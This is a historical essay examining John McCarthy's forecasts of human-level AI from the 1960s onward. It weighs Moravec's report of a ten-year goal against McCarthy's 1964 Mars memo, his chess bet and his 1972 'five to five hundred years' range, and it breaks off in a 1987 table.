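# John McCarthy's forecasts of human-level AI, from the 1960s to the 2000s

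## McCarthy, the Stanford AI project and the meaning of human-level AI

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name and worked on it for half a century. He also made several statements about how long it would take to build a machine as intelligent as a person. A former student wrote that McCarthy founded his research group at Stanford in 1963 with the goal of building one in ten years. By the end of 1972 McCarthy was saying only that it would take between five and five hundred years, and he was still giving that range some thirty years later. How to interpret these statements depends on what he meant by human-level AI and on whether each one was a prediction at all.

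McCarthy took his first degree at the California Institute of Technology in 1948 and a doctorate in mathematics at Princeton in 1951. In Stanford University's *The Dartmouth Workshop*, his own recollection of the period, he traced his interest in AI to a symposium at Caltech in September 1948, where the speakers compared the brain with the computer. The comparison was rather theoretical, since the first stored-program computers were a year away. *John McCarthy*, a National Academy of Sciences memoir by the AI researcher Nilsson (2012), describes his first approach, which used two interacting abstract machines, one representing the brain and the other its surroundings. John von Neumann urged him to write the idea up, but McCarthy doubted it because, even if the "brain" came to behave intelligently, nothing inside it would explicitly represent what a person knows. He wanted computers that represented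 knowledge and reasoned about it.

In August 1955 McCarthy and three others (Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. McCarthy took the lead in writing the proposal and chose the name "artificial intelligence". The four proposed to work from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. In 1958 he began work on Lisp, a programming language for handling symbols and lists, which soon became the usual language of AI research. He moved to Stanford in 1962 as a full professor and stayed. He directed the AI laboratory there from 1965 to 1980, according to Stanford Engineering's obituary, *Stanford's John McCarthy, seminal figure of artificial intelligence is dead at 84*.

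### The Stanford AI project

The laboratory grew out of a small contract from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the research agency of the US Defense Department, which became DARPA in 1972. McCarthy applied to J. C. R. Licklider at ARPA soon after he reached Stanford. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), McCarthy recalled that Licklider did not want to fund him at first, because he felt the two had been too close at the engineering firm where McCarthy used to consult, but eventually agreed. McCarthy asked nobody else for money for AI.

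The ARPA money started on 15 June 1963 and supported six people. That figure comes from the group's own ten-year report, edited in 1973 by its administrator, Lester Earnest. The report survives as SAILDART (1974), a file in an online archive of the laboratory's backup tapes. According to the short history on SAILDART, the project began in a campus building with a PDP-1, a small early computer. McCarthy soon wanted a bigger machine because he expected to run large Lisp programs that reasoned by logic, and those needed memory. He told Aspray that the computer cost about as much as thirty years of one person's work, and that getting it was part of the reason for setting up a large project. He requested the expansion in March 1965 in *Proposal for Expansion of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (McCarthy, 1965), to which Edward Feigenbaum contributed.

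The group had 15 people at the start of 1965, just over 100 in early 1968 and 128 in June 1973. Over the ten years it spent $9.2 million of ARPA's money, of which 43% went on staff, 26% on computers and other equipment, and the rest on running and indirect costs. Smaller sums came from the National Institute of Mental Health, the National Science Foundation and NASA. By 1973 it had become the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, or SAIL. McCarthy said he had simply announced the laboratory and appointed himself director. He dropped it as an organization in 1980 because he no longer wanted to be responsible for finding other people's money.

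McCarthy wrote several of the following statements with ARPA in mind. He recalled that the agency never tried to influence the group's work once the money had arrived. From about 1970, however, its officials grew more impatient and wanted to know what the researchers would do for them in the next two years. The 1972 notes with the range of five to five hundred years are a draft argument for continued DARPA support, so McCarthy was declining to name a date when his sponsor wanted quick results.

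The project's research included speech recognition, computer models of how chemists reason, and proofs that programs are correct. McCarthy told Aspray that logic and robotics were the two motives for the large project. He worked on logic himself, and he encouraged the robotics work but mostly left it to others.

The project included work on logic from its first months. In *Programs with Common Sense*, a project memo of 18 September, McCarthy (1963) observed that programs could already solve some problems that demand high intelligence in people, but that none could yet carry out verbal reasoning simple enough for almost anyone. He proposed writing down what the program knows as sentences in a formal language, probably some part of the predicate calculus (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), and having the program draw conclusions from them. For example, if the sentences state that a door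 is locked, that a locked door opens with its key, and that the key is in the drawer, a program with the goal of getting through the door should conclude that it must open the drawer.

Six years later McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues (1969), in *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*, described the advantages they saw in storing facts as sentences. A person can give the program a new fact without knowing in detail which facts it already holds, and the facts need no particular order. General knowledge about locks also stays separate from the problem of a particular door, so the program can use it again. But they acknowledged that each sentence has to carry much of its context, which makes the whole store very bulky, and that sentences were "rather clearly inappropriate" for visual information.

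Work on vision and robotics was the project's largest area in 1969, in both people and money. In the 1950s researchers had treated pattern recognition as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows the letter A. McCarthy objected that to pick up an object, a robot needs to know where it is, what shape it has and how its parts fit together. His slogan was "Description, not mere discrimination." By spring 1967 a camera and arm could find blocks scattered on a table and sort them into stacks by size, and by 1973 an arm could assemble a car's water pump. The system located the pump body by vision, set the gasket over guide pins, found the cover by touch, drove in six screws and tested that the impeller turned. The tools stood in fixed places and the screws came from a feeder.

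### What human-level AI means

McCarthy gave his plainest definition in the notes of 30 December 1972 (SAILDART, 1972). He wrote that the ultimate goal of AI research is to make "computer programs with all the intellectual abilities of humans". He called this "human level intelligence" in the notes and human-level AI in later work. He expected such programs to do more than match people, because they would add the computer's greater speed, memory and accuracy to the human abilities.

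The word "intellectual" narrows the definition. The 1969 proposal had described the goal as a computer that could perceive, understand and act as only humans then could, which includes seeing and handling objects. In a May 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (SAILDART), McCarthy called vision a major scientific problem but "mainly separable from the main problem" of AI. On that view, a program might reach human level without a body, and a robot might fall well short of it despite being nimble.

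The word "all" sets the hardest requirement, as chess shows. A program that beats every human player needs only the kinds of facts that the rules specify in advance: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few details of the game so far, such as whether a king has already moved. Suppose its owner asks whether she should wait for an opponent who has not turned up, when the hall closes at six and the trains are on strike. Any adult could make a sensible attempt at an answer. The chess program has nothing to work with, because nobody gave it information about trains, and nobody could have listed beforehand every fact that might bear on the answer.

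McCarthy wrote in 1972 that the tasks researchers had managed to program drew on only some of the mechanisms of human intellect, and that machines did much better than people when a task needed only mechanisms that researchers understood. If he was right, a superhuman score at one task is weak evidence about other tasks, because the first may need only the part of intelligence that people already know how to program. Chess was not yet such a task in 1972, when he listed it with theorem proving among those that known mechanisms could handle to a limited extent.

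Some of McCarthy's contemporaries expected more from chess than he did. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that young AI researchers of the 1950s and 60s believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. The passage appears in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review of old predictions by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. McCarthy called chess and other board games the "Drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient to study. Understanding the fly teaches a geneticist something about heredity in general, but leaves most of the animal kingdom still to be studied.

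He was also wary of systems that leave the awkward part to a person. In the abstract of a 1998 lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that slow progress had led many researchers to redefine AI so that people did some of the work that a human-level program should do. He used nearly the same words for a public lecture at Stanford in March 2004. Sinderson (2004) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Towards Human-level AI*. If a person must first decide which facts are relevant before the program reasons from them, the program skips the step that the owner of the chess machine needed. McCarthy called her situation, in which no one can fix in advance what may matter, the common sense informatic situation.

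None of this provides a test for human-level AI. In a 2005 manifesto on the future of AI, McCarthy granted that the goal was "not directly definable". The 1972 wording works well enough for ruling things out, but it doesn't list the intellectual abilities of humans, so an examiner couldn't confirm that a machine had all of them. That makes any forecast of human-level AI harder to score than a forecast of a Moon landing, because two people could agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it has reached human level.

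### Aims, forecasts and conditions

Writers who quote McCarthy tend to treat all his remarks as forecasts, but several were aims or conditions. An aim is what a project sets out to build, whether or not its founder expects to succeed by a given date. A forecast is a statement of when something will happen, or of how probable it is by some date. A condition is a statement of what has to happen first.

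The founder of a laboratory states an aim by announcing that it will work towards a machine that translates novels as well as the best human translators. A publisher who thinks there is an even chance of buying such a machine by 2050 has made a forecast. A translator who says that no machine will manage it until someone works out how to carry a joke from one language to another has stated a condition. Her condition implies a date only when combined with a belief about how soon someone will meet it, and she may think that will happen next year or never.

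The 1969 proposal names an ultimate goal but doesn't forecast when it will be reached. McCarthy and his colleagues wrote that no one could say how long it would take, because fundamental discoveries remained. The memo of May 1973 is easier to mistake for a forecast, because McCarthy wrote that it will "ultimately be possible" to make machines capable of any intellectual task humans can do. But he gave no date and no probability by a date, and further down he denied that anyone knew enough to plan a programme with a substantial chance of success in a specific time.

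McCarthy's remark that AI needed so many Einsteins and a fraction of a Manhattan Project is phrased as a condition. The ten-year target of 1963 is a goal, and its wording comes from his former student, the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published it in 1988. The goal alone does not show whether McCarthy expected to succeed in ten years. His range of five to five hundred years is a forecast, though a very wide one.

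McCarthy was still discussing the subject in 2006, at a symposium of fellows of the main American AI society. According to notes taken there, MIT CSAIL's *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he asked when human-level AI would come and mentioned a "blunder" by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The table lists dated statements from 1963 to 2006.

| Year | Statement, in brief | Kind of document | First-hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
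| 1963 | Goal of a fully intelligent machine in a decade | Book by Moravec (1988), as cited by Coefficient Giving | No |
| 1969 | No one can say how long it will take | Funding proposal to ARPA, McCarthy and colleagues | Yes, with co-authors |
| 1972 | Between five and five hundred years | Notes arguing for DARPA support, SAILDART | Yes |
| 1973 | Possible in the end; no plan can promise a date | Memo on the state of the field, SAILDART | Yes |
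| 2004 | Programs must first handle the common sense informatic situation | Lecture abstract, forwarded by Sinderson | Yes, in a forwarded copy |
| 2006 | Asks when human-level AI will come | Notes of a symposium talk, MIT CSAIL | No |

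## The aim of a fully intelligent machine within a decade

The evidence for the ten-year target is one sentence in *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec's 1988 book about the future of robots. Moravec wrote on page 20 that McCarthy's project started in 1963 with the "then-plausible goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a ...". If this was a forecast, McCarthy expected such a machine by 1973 and was badly wrong. But it may have been only an aim, in which case we can't tell from it how likely he thought success was.

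In the Coefficient Giving review of old forecasts, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the phrase as an example of the field's early optimism. He tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context, but for this one he cites only Moravec. He doesn't quote the surrounding text, where Moravec may have explained how he knew.

### Moravec as a witness

Moravec was not there in 1963. He turned 15 that November, according to his CV, *Hans P. Moravec*. He began his doctoral work at Stanford in 1973, according to *Stanford Cart in 1979*, and received his PhD in 1980. He published his account 25 years after the event, and he must have learned of the target from somebody else or from a document, perhaps from McCarthy himself, an older researcher or an old funding proposal.

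He was well placed to hear about it. He called McCarthy his advisor in his 2004 essay *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and he began his doctorate in the year the decade ended, when the laboratory was compiling the report on its first ten years. A new student might easily have heard people compare the project's results with its original aims, though this is only a guess about where the story came from.

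Moravec's founding date of 1963 is roughly right. Lester Earnest, the laboratory's administrator, wrote in his memoir *John McCarthy (1927-2011)* that the project started in late 1962, because McCarthy moved back to Stanford then. The first ARPA money arrived in 1963. But Moravec could have taken the year from the laboratory's official history, so getting it right adds little credibility to his claim about the ten-year target.

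The story also suited Moravec's theory that robotics had lacked computing power, whereas McCarthy believed it had lacked ideas. Moravec's doctoral robot, the Cart, took about five hours to get through an obstacle course while a large computer worked out its route over a radio link. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* Moravec wrote that the power available to robotics only began to rise above 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) in about 1990. He estimated that matching the brain's function would take 100 trillion operations per second. If an operation counts as one instruction, the robotics researchers of earlier decades had at most a hundred-millionth of the power they needed.

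On that view McCarthy's target was hopeless from the start, but he could reasonably believe in it because nobody in 1963 had done the calculation. Moravec's word "then-plausible" fits this argument, but it is his own judgment of the target and doesn't show how likely McCarthy thought success was. Moravec didn't need to invent the target to make his case, though an early and confident deadline helped it.

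Second-hand reports of AI forecasts from this period can be badly wrong. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser recounts that Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, later complained that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Moravec deserves more trust than Darrach. He knew McCarthy for years and worked in the field, and by writing "then-plausible" he excuses McCarthy more than he embarrasses him.

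Still, nobody else who might have confirmed the target mentions it. When Aspray interviewed him in March 1989, the year after *Mind Children* appeared, McCarthy described the start of the project without mentioning a ten-year goal. He didn't mention one in *Oral History of John McCarthy* either, when he told Nilsson (2007) how the laboratory began and talked about computer vision, robots that pick things up and the money for a bigger computer. Earnest's memoir doesn't mention one. These omissions are only weak evidence against it, because neither interviewer asked about a target and Aspray was mainly interested in who paid for what.

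The 1964 memo and the 1969 proposal don't give the ten-year date either, so no known document by McCarthy from the 1960s supports it. One may exist, most naturally in his first application to ARPA. He told Aspray that the old proposals survived at Stanford, although finding them would be a fairly substantial job.

### A machine for exploring Mars

The best first-hand evidence of what McCarthy expected in these years is a short memo dated 15 June 1964, exactly a year after the ARPA money started. *Computer Control of a Machine for Exploring Mars* (McCarthy, 1964) discusses a General Electric study of an unmanned Mars lander called Beagle, after Darwin's ship. The lander would weigh 5,000 pounds, run on 300 watts, arrive in 1969 or 1971 and spend a year looking for life.

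General Electric had not discussed making the lander mobile. McCarthy thought it should move, even if its power supply limited it to between 10 and 100 centimetres a second, because it might land on bare rock or in a ditch, and because moving would let it look for life in more than one place. He also wanted a computer to run the whole machine. Earlier probes had carried separate experiments that shared little more than power and a radio. Under his plan, each experiment would be a program that used the same cameras, arms and wheels, and scientists could send up new programs once the early results came in.

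Movement was what made the plan a problem for AI. A command from Earth would take effect only after a delay of between six and twenty-five minutes, so nobody could steer the machine round a boulder by remote control. It would have to recognize obstacles and avoid them by itself. McCarthy went through the jobs that called for some intelligence and judged which of them a program could do. He thought many were within or near the reach of existing programming:

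- sending data at the best rate for the distance to Earth, and holding back the less urgent items
- compressing measurements and pictures
- recognizing types of terrain, obstacles and materials
- coordinating the "hands", the wheels and the devices that collected samples.

All of this depended on people being able to reprogram the machine when it encountered something unexpected. He did not expect that by 1970 anyone would be able to program in a person's idea of what is interesting, or define life well enough for the machine to recognize any form of it. He also did not expect the machine to adapt to every kind of terrain, including swamps and mountains, without further instructions.

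Suppose the camera picks up a green crust on the shaded side of a rock. A geologist on the spot would scrape some off, even though no one had told her to look for green crusts. McCarthy's machine would do so only if someone on Earth noticed the crust in the picture and sent the order. His first two exclusions cover this kind of judgement, which an expedition would rely on every day.

McCarthy wrote that if researchers completely solved artificial intelligence, a computer on Mars with no control from Earth could send back everything that a large manned expedition could learn. But he thought it "very unlikely" that machines would achieve results comparable to manned exploration within the next twenty years, or by 1984.

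This is difficult to reconcile with a forecast of full intelligence by 1973. Write H for the event that someone builds a fully intelligent machine by 1973, and M for the event that a machine on Mars matches a manned expedition by 1984. M is at least as probable as H and M together, so

P(M) ≥ P(H) × P(M given H), and therefore P(H) ≤ P(M) / P(M given H).

McCarthy gave no numbers, but suppose that "very unlikely" means a one in ten chance, and that a fully intelligent machine in 1973 would give an even chance of matching an expedition on Mars by 1984. Then the chance of full intelligence by 1973 is at most 0.1 / 0.5, or one in five. For McCarthy to have thought success by 1973 as likely as not, he would have had to believe that, even with such a machine, the chance of putting it to work on Mars by 1984 was at most one in five.

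Someone could hold those beliefs together, because an expedition needs hands, tools and power as well as intelligence, and a fully intelligent program might need a computer far too heavy for any rocket. But McCarthy wrote that he was quite sure a suitable computer would be available. He asked for one that weighed 100 pounds, used 40 watts and held about 130,000 words of memory, or roughly 780 kilobytes.

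He was too optimistic about that. According to the Fermat's Library commentary on the memo, NASA cancelled the programme in 1967. The two Viking landers that reached Mars in 1976 could not move, and their computers had 18 kilobytes of memory each. McCarthy overestimated the hardware of the next few years, but in the same six-page memo he was cautious about machine intelligence over the next twenty.

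His caution also went against his interests. He was trying to persuade people to put a computer in charge of a very expensive spacecraft, and he offered Stanford's help with designing it. Promising that the machine would soon explore as well as astronauts would have made the project more attractive, so there is good reason to take the twenty-year remark as his real opinion in June 1964.

### Chess, soldering and a summer at Dartmouth

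McCarthy was much less careful about particular tasks. Earnest wrote in *John McCarthy (1927-2011)* that in 1968 McCarthy bet the chess master David Levy $1,000 that the world champion would be a computer by 1978. He lost and had to pay. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, nineteen years after the deadline.

In the usual version of the bet, a program only had to beat Levy himself, an international master who was much weaker than the world champion. Earnest worked at the laboratory when McCarthy made the bet, but he wrote the memoir more than forty years later, after McCarthy's death, and may have misremembered what the program had to do. In either version, McCarthy bet money that chess programs would improve greatly by 1978.

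McCarthy had some reason to be wary. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and that deadline had just passed. In 1965 McCarthy's chess program had played a match against a Moscow institute's program, with moves sent by telegraph. Neither program played very well, and the Russian one won. McCarthy attributed the result mainly to the Russians' strength in chess.

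The bet suggests that he thought success in chess was fairly likely, though the memoir doesn't give the odds. If each side staked the same amount, a bettor who cared only about the money would accept only if they thought they had a better than even chance of winning. But people also make bets like this for fun or to show confidence in their field, so the bet is only weak evidence of what he expected.

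It is harder to infer from the bet what McCarthy expected about human-level AI. Somebody who expected a fully intelligent machine by 1973 would have thought the bet almost certain to pay off, since the machine would have had five more years to become good at chess. But the bet would have been just as attractive to somebody who thought that chess programs would keep improving and that the rest of human intelligence was a long way off. McCarthy's position in 1969, a year after the bet, was close to the second. In a proposal to ARPA that year, he and his colleagues declined to put a date on the ultimate goal.

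Besides the chess bet, McCarthy misjudged how soon a robot could assemble a Heathkit, a set of electronic parts that hobbyists wired and soldered together at home. He told Aspray in a 1989 interview that in his first proposal he expected to have a robot doing this "in a couple of years", and that no one had yet got a robot to do it.

Part of the trouble was that McCarthy had assumed he could buy a suitable arm, because engineers had made rapid progress during the Second World War on remote-controlled arms for handling radioactive material. He didn't realize that the progress had stopped when the war ended. "One only recognizes the difficulties that one can immediately see," he told Aspray. He had seen the assembly job as a programming problem, and he discovered the problem with the arms only when he needed one.

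McCarthy similarly said he was always expecting his theoretical ideas to reach the point where he would want to run them on a computer, but in 1989 he described himself as still a theorist.

McCarthy had earlier hoped for quick progress from the Dartmouth workshop. In their proposal, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a study by ten people over two months in the summer of 1956. McCarthy told Nilsson that he had heard about summer workshops run by the Defense Department and thought that, with enough smart people, "one could make substantial progress in a summer". He said this turned out to be "very much over optimistic". The Rockefeller Foundation gave only half the money requested, and the participants came at different times and mostly carried on with their own research.

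In 1955, McCarthy hoped for much less than a fully intelligent machine. He admitted to having expected too much of a meeting, but the meeting could have made substantial progress and still left human-level AI decades away. His 2006 slides, titled "Human-level AI is harder than it seemed", are more directly relevant. He concedes in the title that he had once thought the whole problem easier, but he could have thought so without ever expecting it to be solved within ten years.

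McCarthy expected success too early in each of these cases, which range from a summer's work to a ten-year bet. This makes it easier to believe that he could also have been too optimistic about human-level AI. But he could picture these tasks in some detail, and human-level AI much less clearly, so his optimism about them does not show that he had a date in mind for human-level AI.

### An aim or a forecast

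Moravec used the word "goal", and people can set a deadline for a goal without predicting that they will meet it. A team crossing a desert might aim to finish in ten days but pack water for twenty. The target will make them walk faster, but the amount of water is a better guide to how long they think the crossing may take. McCarthy's closest equivalent to that kind of planning is the Mars memo, where he had to say what engineers could count on.

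There is good evidence that McCarthy's laboratory aimed for human-level AI. In slides dated 23 March 2004, McCarthy wrote that all the early workers in AI took human level as the goal, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited goals arrived only in the 1970s. He counted himself among those early workers, so it would have been odd for his laboratory to aim lower. The slides support Moravec's statement that the goal was a "fully intelligent machine", but they have no bearing on his statement that it was to be built within a decade.

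"Fully intelligent" is Moravec's wording too. McCarthy had written down his own standard earlier, in notes among his papers that the archive dates to between 1946 and 1956. Searson (2022) quotes them in *The computer got it wrong*. McCarthy counted a thinking machine as successful if it could do any task commonly regarded as intellectual, and do it as well as an intelligent human. He added that it need not be able to solve every intellectual problem that someone might formulate. If he had this standard in mind in 1963, the machine would not have to be a genius, but it would have to do the many ordinary things that no program could then do, such as simple verbal reasoning.

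The strongest argument for reading the decade as a forecast is that other people were making bold forecasts. Muehlhauser collected several dated statements by Simon, Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good. The table lists them alongside what is on record for McCarthy.

| Person | Year | What was to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer becomes world chess champion | 1967 |
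| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
| Good | 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| McCarthy, according to Moravec | 1963 | A fully intelligent machine (a goal) | 1973 |
| McCarthy | 1964 | A Mars machine matches a manned expedition | "Very unlikely" by 1984 |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI substantially solved | Within a generation |
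| McCarthy, according to Earnest | 1968 | A computer becomes world chess champion | 1978 |

Good's 1959 estimate was twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it happened within a century at all. The dates in the table are calculated from that estimate. Simon's 1960 statement is weaker than it looks, because he also said that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as handling rough terrain and some kinds of problem solving, and Muehlhauser doubts that he was talking about human-level AI.

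A forecast of a fully intelligent machine by 1973 would have made McCarthy one of the boldest in an already bold group. Good's range just reaches that year, but his central estimate was 1979. McCarthy could plausibly have made a ten-year forecast in 1963, since his peers' predictions were bold enough that it would not have seemed foolish. But if he had made a prediction bolder than Simon's or Good's, other people would probably have quoted it at the time, as they quoted Simon's, and the only trace of it is a sentence from 1988.

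The views of McCarthy's sponsor are another reason for doubt. J. C. R. Licklider, who gave McCarthy his first ARPA contract, had discussed the timing of AI in a widely read paper of 1960. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980. He treated even that as uncertain, writing that the last fifteen of those twenty years "may be 10 or 500". McCarthy would have gained little by promising him a fully intelligent machine by 1973. Presenting the same goal as an ambition would have done no harm, since Licklider could fund the work without believing it would succeed within ten years.

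McCarthy later told Nilsson that logic was one of the areas that had "induced expectations of short term success", and he named neural networks as another. He was talking about people in the field over several decades. Although he was the leading advocate of logic in AI, he did not say that he had shared the expectation.

The evidence suggests that the decade was an aim rather than a forecast. Moravec called it a goal, and the only estimate in McCarthy's own words from within two years of the founding points to a date after 1984. No first-hand evidence from the 1960s conflicts with the idea that he set a ten-year target and doubted he would meet it. He may have expected success by 1973 when he applied for the money, and then changed his mind before he wrote about Mars, after about a year of trying to program a computer with common sense.

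## "Between five and five hundred years": the argument and its later versions

The earliest known text in which McCarthy gave this range is a set of notes he saved on 30 December 1972. He described them in the opening line as aimed at justifying continued DARPA support for AI research, particularly the Stanford project. The agency had taken the name DARPA only that year, so he probably wrote them in 1972. The decade that Moravec later described had less than a year left.

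An estimate of five to five hundred years is of little use to a sponsor. An official who believed human-level AI would take five years might hope to see it before he changed jobs, but if it took five hundred, he was funding work that would succeed centuries after his death. ARPA's officials were impatient for results by then, and McCarthy could have offered them industrial robots without mentioning human-level AI.

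Because the forecast was vague, nobody could later accuse the laboratory of missing a date. McCarthy went on to argue that AI was a long-term research project like physics, chemistry or mathematics, and that researchers had had little time. He dated AI as a science from Alan Turing's 1950 paper, and wrote that Stanford and MIT had suitable computers only by 1967.

So the fact that the estimate was unattractive doesn't prove that it was candid. Better evidence of candor is that McCarthy said much the same when he was not asking for money. In his 1973 memo on the state of the field (SAILDART holds a copy dated April 1975), he set aside the question of support and still said that no one could plan for a date.

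### The argument of 1972

McCarthy's reasoning in the notes takes only a few sentences:

1. Researchers have not fully identified the main problems they will have to solve.
2. Solving them will take at least one "major stroke of genius", and possibly more.
3. After that, human-level AI may be only a few years away, or it may need many more discoveries, one after another.
4. So all anyone can say is that it will take between five and five hundred years.

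He added that he did not want the vague estimate to suggest that the field was standing still. He said that understanding had advanced and would continue to, and that this progress would show in the problems computers could solve.

Researchers can measure their progress without knowing how much remains to be done to reach human-level AI, but some of that progress may not lead there. McCarthy (2004), in slides for a talk that March, doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term payoff was on any path to human-level AI.

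### Guessing without a list of the problems

If researchers don't know what the problems are, they can't make a schedule by adding up the time each will take. They can still make a best guess from how long comparable things have taken.

From 1900, archaeologists on Crete dug up clay tablets in two scripts that nobody could read. A scholar in 1910 could not have listed the steps to a decipherment, but she could have looked at how long hieroglyphs and cuneiform had taken and said she expected a solution within sixty years. She would have been right about Linear B, which Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952, but scholars still could not read Linear A at the end of the century.

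McCarthy was right that nobody could give a "definite answer". But he also wrote that the range was all anyone could give, which doesn't follow. He could have said which part of the range he thought more likely, or named a year he thought equally likely to be too early or too late. I. J. Good had offered a central guess in 1959, when the field was even younger.

McCarthy's best reply is that such a guess depends on which scientific problem AI is compared with. In the 1973 memo he compared AI with genetics before DNA, with embryology and with high-energy physics. In a debate in London in the early 1970s he mentioned turbulence, which physicists had studied for a hundred years without fully understanding it. A comparison with genetics gives an estimate in decades, but turbulence provides no estimate because the problem was still unsolved.

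DARPA might also have treated a single number as a promise. That is a good reason not to publish a best guess, but some of McCarthy's later remarks suggest that he had one.

### The stroke of genius

McCarthy wrote in the notes that a stroke of genius was clearly required, but he didn't argue for it. The closest he came to giving evidence was observing, a few lines earlier, that known mechanisms had only limited success in chess and theorem proving. This suggests that something was missing, but it might have been a great idea, a faster computer, or many modest improvements by people of ordinary talent.

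In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of answers for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough for human-level AI "if only we knew how to program them". He gave this only as an opinion, while Moravec, who held almost the opposite view, had numbers to support his.

He had a better argument that an important idea can be missing without anyone noticing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft article for *Collier's Encyclopedia*, McCarthy (1978) described a program that a chess master had written. It examined the seven most plausible moves, seven replies to each, and so on for four moves in all, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions.

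The chess master had not noticed that most of this work was unnecessary. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then tries another move and sees that the opponent can reply by capturing its queen for nothing. It can reject that move without looking at the other six replies. If it happens to try the best moves first, it needs to examine only 97 of the 2,401 positions.

Programmers call this method alpha-beta pruning. McCarthy wrote that all human players use it, whether they realize it or not. He thought programs most likely still lacked other features of human play that would seem just as obvious once somebody pointed them out.

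Alpha-beta fits McCarthy's 1972 argument quite well. Nobody could have listed it as an unsolved problem before thinking of it, and programmers could use it as soon as somebody had. But it is a small idea that reduced the computation needed for an existing kind of search. It gives no reason to think that one idea, or any particular number of them, separates such programs from human-level AI.

Chess also provides evidence against McCarthy. In the 1978 draft he wrote that champion-level play "without excessive computation" would require new ideas. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with excessive computation, doing many millions of times as much computing as a human player by McCarthy's own later account. Mostly known methods on a fast enough machine had reached a goal that seemed to need more insight into human thinking.

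McCarthy could answer that the rules of chess fix in advance which facts matter, and that brute force would work less well on problems without such rules. That may be right, but it is an argument about which problems need new ideas, and in 1972 he had said only that the need was clear.

McCarthy later sounded a little less certain. In 2004 he wrote that fundamental new ideas were "most likely" needed. In his 2007 answers, he attributed this belief to most AI researchers, but acknowledged that a few people expected to succeed by writing many more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts.

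### Five years and five hundred

The low end of the range requires the decisive idea to come at once and to leave only a few years' work. McCarthy's own laboratory had taken nearly four years from its first ARPA funding to build a system that sorted blocks with a camera and arm. At that rate, five years looks far too short to produce a program with all the intellectual abilities of humans, unless the machine could do much of the remaining work itself.

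In his 2007 answers, McCarthy wrote that somebody would eventually build a "child machine", which improves by reading and learning from experience. He also thought that an AI system might raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, although no existing system was good enough to begin. These two possibilities make the best defence of his five-year lower bound, but he did not use them to defend it, and he mentioned neither in the 1972 notes.

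The upper figure of five hundred years is harder to justify. If the discoveries must come one after another, the total time depends on how many are needed and how long each one takes, and McCarthy estimated neither. Ten discoveries at fifty years each would take five hundred years, but the number needed might just as well be thirty.

In the 1973 memo, McCarthy argued that human-level AI was possible because intelligence is a mechanism, and people can understand any mechanism and implement it on a computer. This is a reason to expect success eventually, but it sets no limit on how long success will take.

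The range may have been little more than a figure of speech. Licklider had used "10 or 500" years similarly in 1960, and McCarthy may have remembered the phrase. Minsky used a similar one at a meeting of the American AI society in August 1984. *Thinking About Thinking* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account of the meeting, quotes him as saying that people would understand intelligence, and grow contemptuous of it, "in the next ten or a thousand years".

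In phrases like "between five and five hundred years", the large number means that the speaker has no idea how long it could take, so it would be pedantic to call McCarthy wrong if human-level AI arrived after 501 years. The small number matters more, because a sponsor who is sure that nothing will happen soon can learn from it that something might.

### From "far off" to a date for robot servants

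McCarthy gave no number of years in the 1978 encyclopedia draft. He wrote that no existing program had any general picture of the world or of what happens in it. He thought human-level intelligence outside narrow domains would stay "far off" until somebody fixed this.

Most readers of an encyclopedia would have understood McCarthy to mean several decades at least, and he would hardly have put it that way if he had thought a breakthrough likely within a few years. Strictly speaking, though, his statement is compatible with five years, because the breakthrough could have come the following week, and human-level AI would then no longer have been far off.

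In an interview before the 1984 meeting, McCarthy told Johnson that things had gone more slowly than he had hoped, but perhaps not more slowly than he had expected. He added that he had not thought the problems were almost solved. This fits with his having set a ten-year target in 1963 while doubting that he would meet it. However, he was recalling his expectations from two decades earlier and may have misremembered them.

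In the same interview McCarthy considered both of the possibilities he had described in 1972. Somebody might soon have a really brilliant idea, and that might be enough. But according to Johnson, McCarthy accepted that the field was most likely at the beginning of a long, slow progression, whereas in 1972 he had not said which possibility he favoured. The words "most likely" come from Johnson's summary, not a quotation, but McCarthy's next quoted remark, that AI might take as long as genetics, supports them.

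The range reappears in *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), a file containing the questions for a two-part interview with McCarthy and his draft answers. The last question was what he foresaw in the next five to ten years and in the next fifty. He replied that AI had conceptual problems that nobody had yet formulated. When people asked him how long human-level intelligence would take, he wrote, he could "only say between 5 and 500 years", which suggests that this was by then his usual answer.

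He was more definite about other things, as the table shows.

| What McCarthy expected | When, counting from January 1987 |
|---|---|
| A personal adviser, for example a program that suggests combining several errands in one trip | Feasible "shortly" |
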